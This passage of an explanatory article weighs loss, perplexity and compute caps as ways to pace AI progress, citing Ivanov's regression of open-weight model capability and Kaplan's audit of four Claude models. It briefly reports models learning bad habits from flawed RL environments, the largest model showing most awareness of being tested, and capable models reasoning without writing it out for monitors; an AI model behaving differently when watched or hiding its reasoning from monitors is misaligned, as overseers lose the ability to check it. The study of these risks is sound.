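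Ivanov gives an extreme case in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to tokens that occur, but it can be arbitrarily capable. People would notice a model like that, but they might miss a subtler version.

A limit on pretraining could also push companies towards more RL, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, and a model can learn bad habits from a flaw in just one. Kaplan compared four Claude models that went through the later stages of training together. Their misalignment scores in an automated audit (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, through 3.10 and 2.79, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

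This argument depends only on the order of the four scores, but even the order may mislead. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested. He acknowledges the opposing risk that models with lower losses can do more without writing out their reasoning for people to monitor.

### How much would a limit slow progress?

Ivanov estimated how fast models improve when their loss stays the same. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and measured their base models' losses on text from after their training data ended. He adjusted for the different ways of dividing text into tokens, then fitted a formula of this form:

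$$\text{ECI}=a+b\times\text{loss}+c\times\text{release date}$$

The coefficient c, the yearly gain at a fixed loss, was 6.9 ECI points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is about 52% as fast (interval 35 to 75%) as the best open-weight models, which improved by 13.3 points a year. The result hardly changed when Ivanov used web text or a miscellaneous mixture instead of code. This partly answers the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that recent models train more on code, which could distort OpenAI's chart.

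If the estimate also holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, especially if a cap left RL and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve. Anthropic's Sonnet models are also a reason for caution, because they gained 10.5 AECI points at an unchanged loss between June 2024 and February 2025. That is about 16 points a year, more than twice Ivanov's rate, though it may partly reflect a one-off gain from the shift to reasoning models.

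The 52% figure also depends on each ECI point representing the same amount of capability across the scale. Ivanov's first rate averages over weak and strong models, while the second covers only the best. If points near the top represented more capability than points lower down, the true share would probably be below 52%.

### Compute limits and combined limits

Companies and governments could instead limit compute, which has a fixed unit and a true zero, but compute has the same weakness as loss. 机器之心 reports that laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ training operations to identify the most advanced models, and that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, including some that were the most capable models at the time. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had warned that laws relied on pretraining scale while companies were turning to reasoning at the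 time of use.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit all the compute that companies use to improve capabilities, including RL, not just the compute for a single training run. "Half as much compute" has a clear meaning, but halving the compute need not halve the progress. The limit would also need a definition of which work counts, and Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI.

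Kaplan wants to keep using loss as an early warning and also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki also proposed using other measurements, so they disagree mainly about how much should depend on loss.

A combined limit could apply as soon as a model crossed any one of several thresholds. For example, a rule that applied at a loss below 0.88 or an AECI score above 145 would have covered both GPT-4.5 and o3. Each threshold requires only a stable test that puts models in order. A company could check the loss before starting RL, but it could check the AECI score only after training the more capable model.
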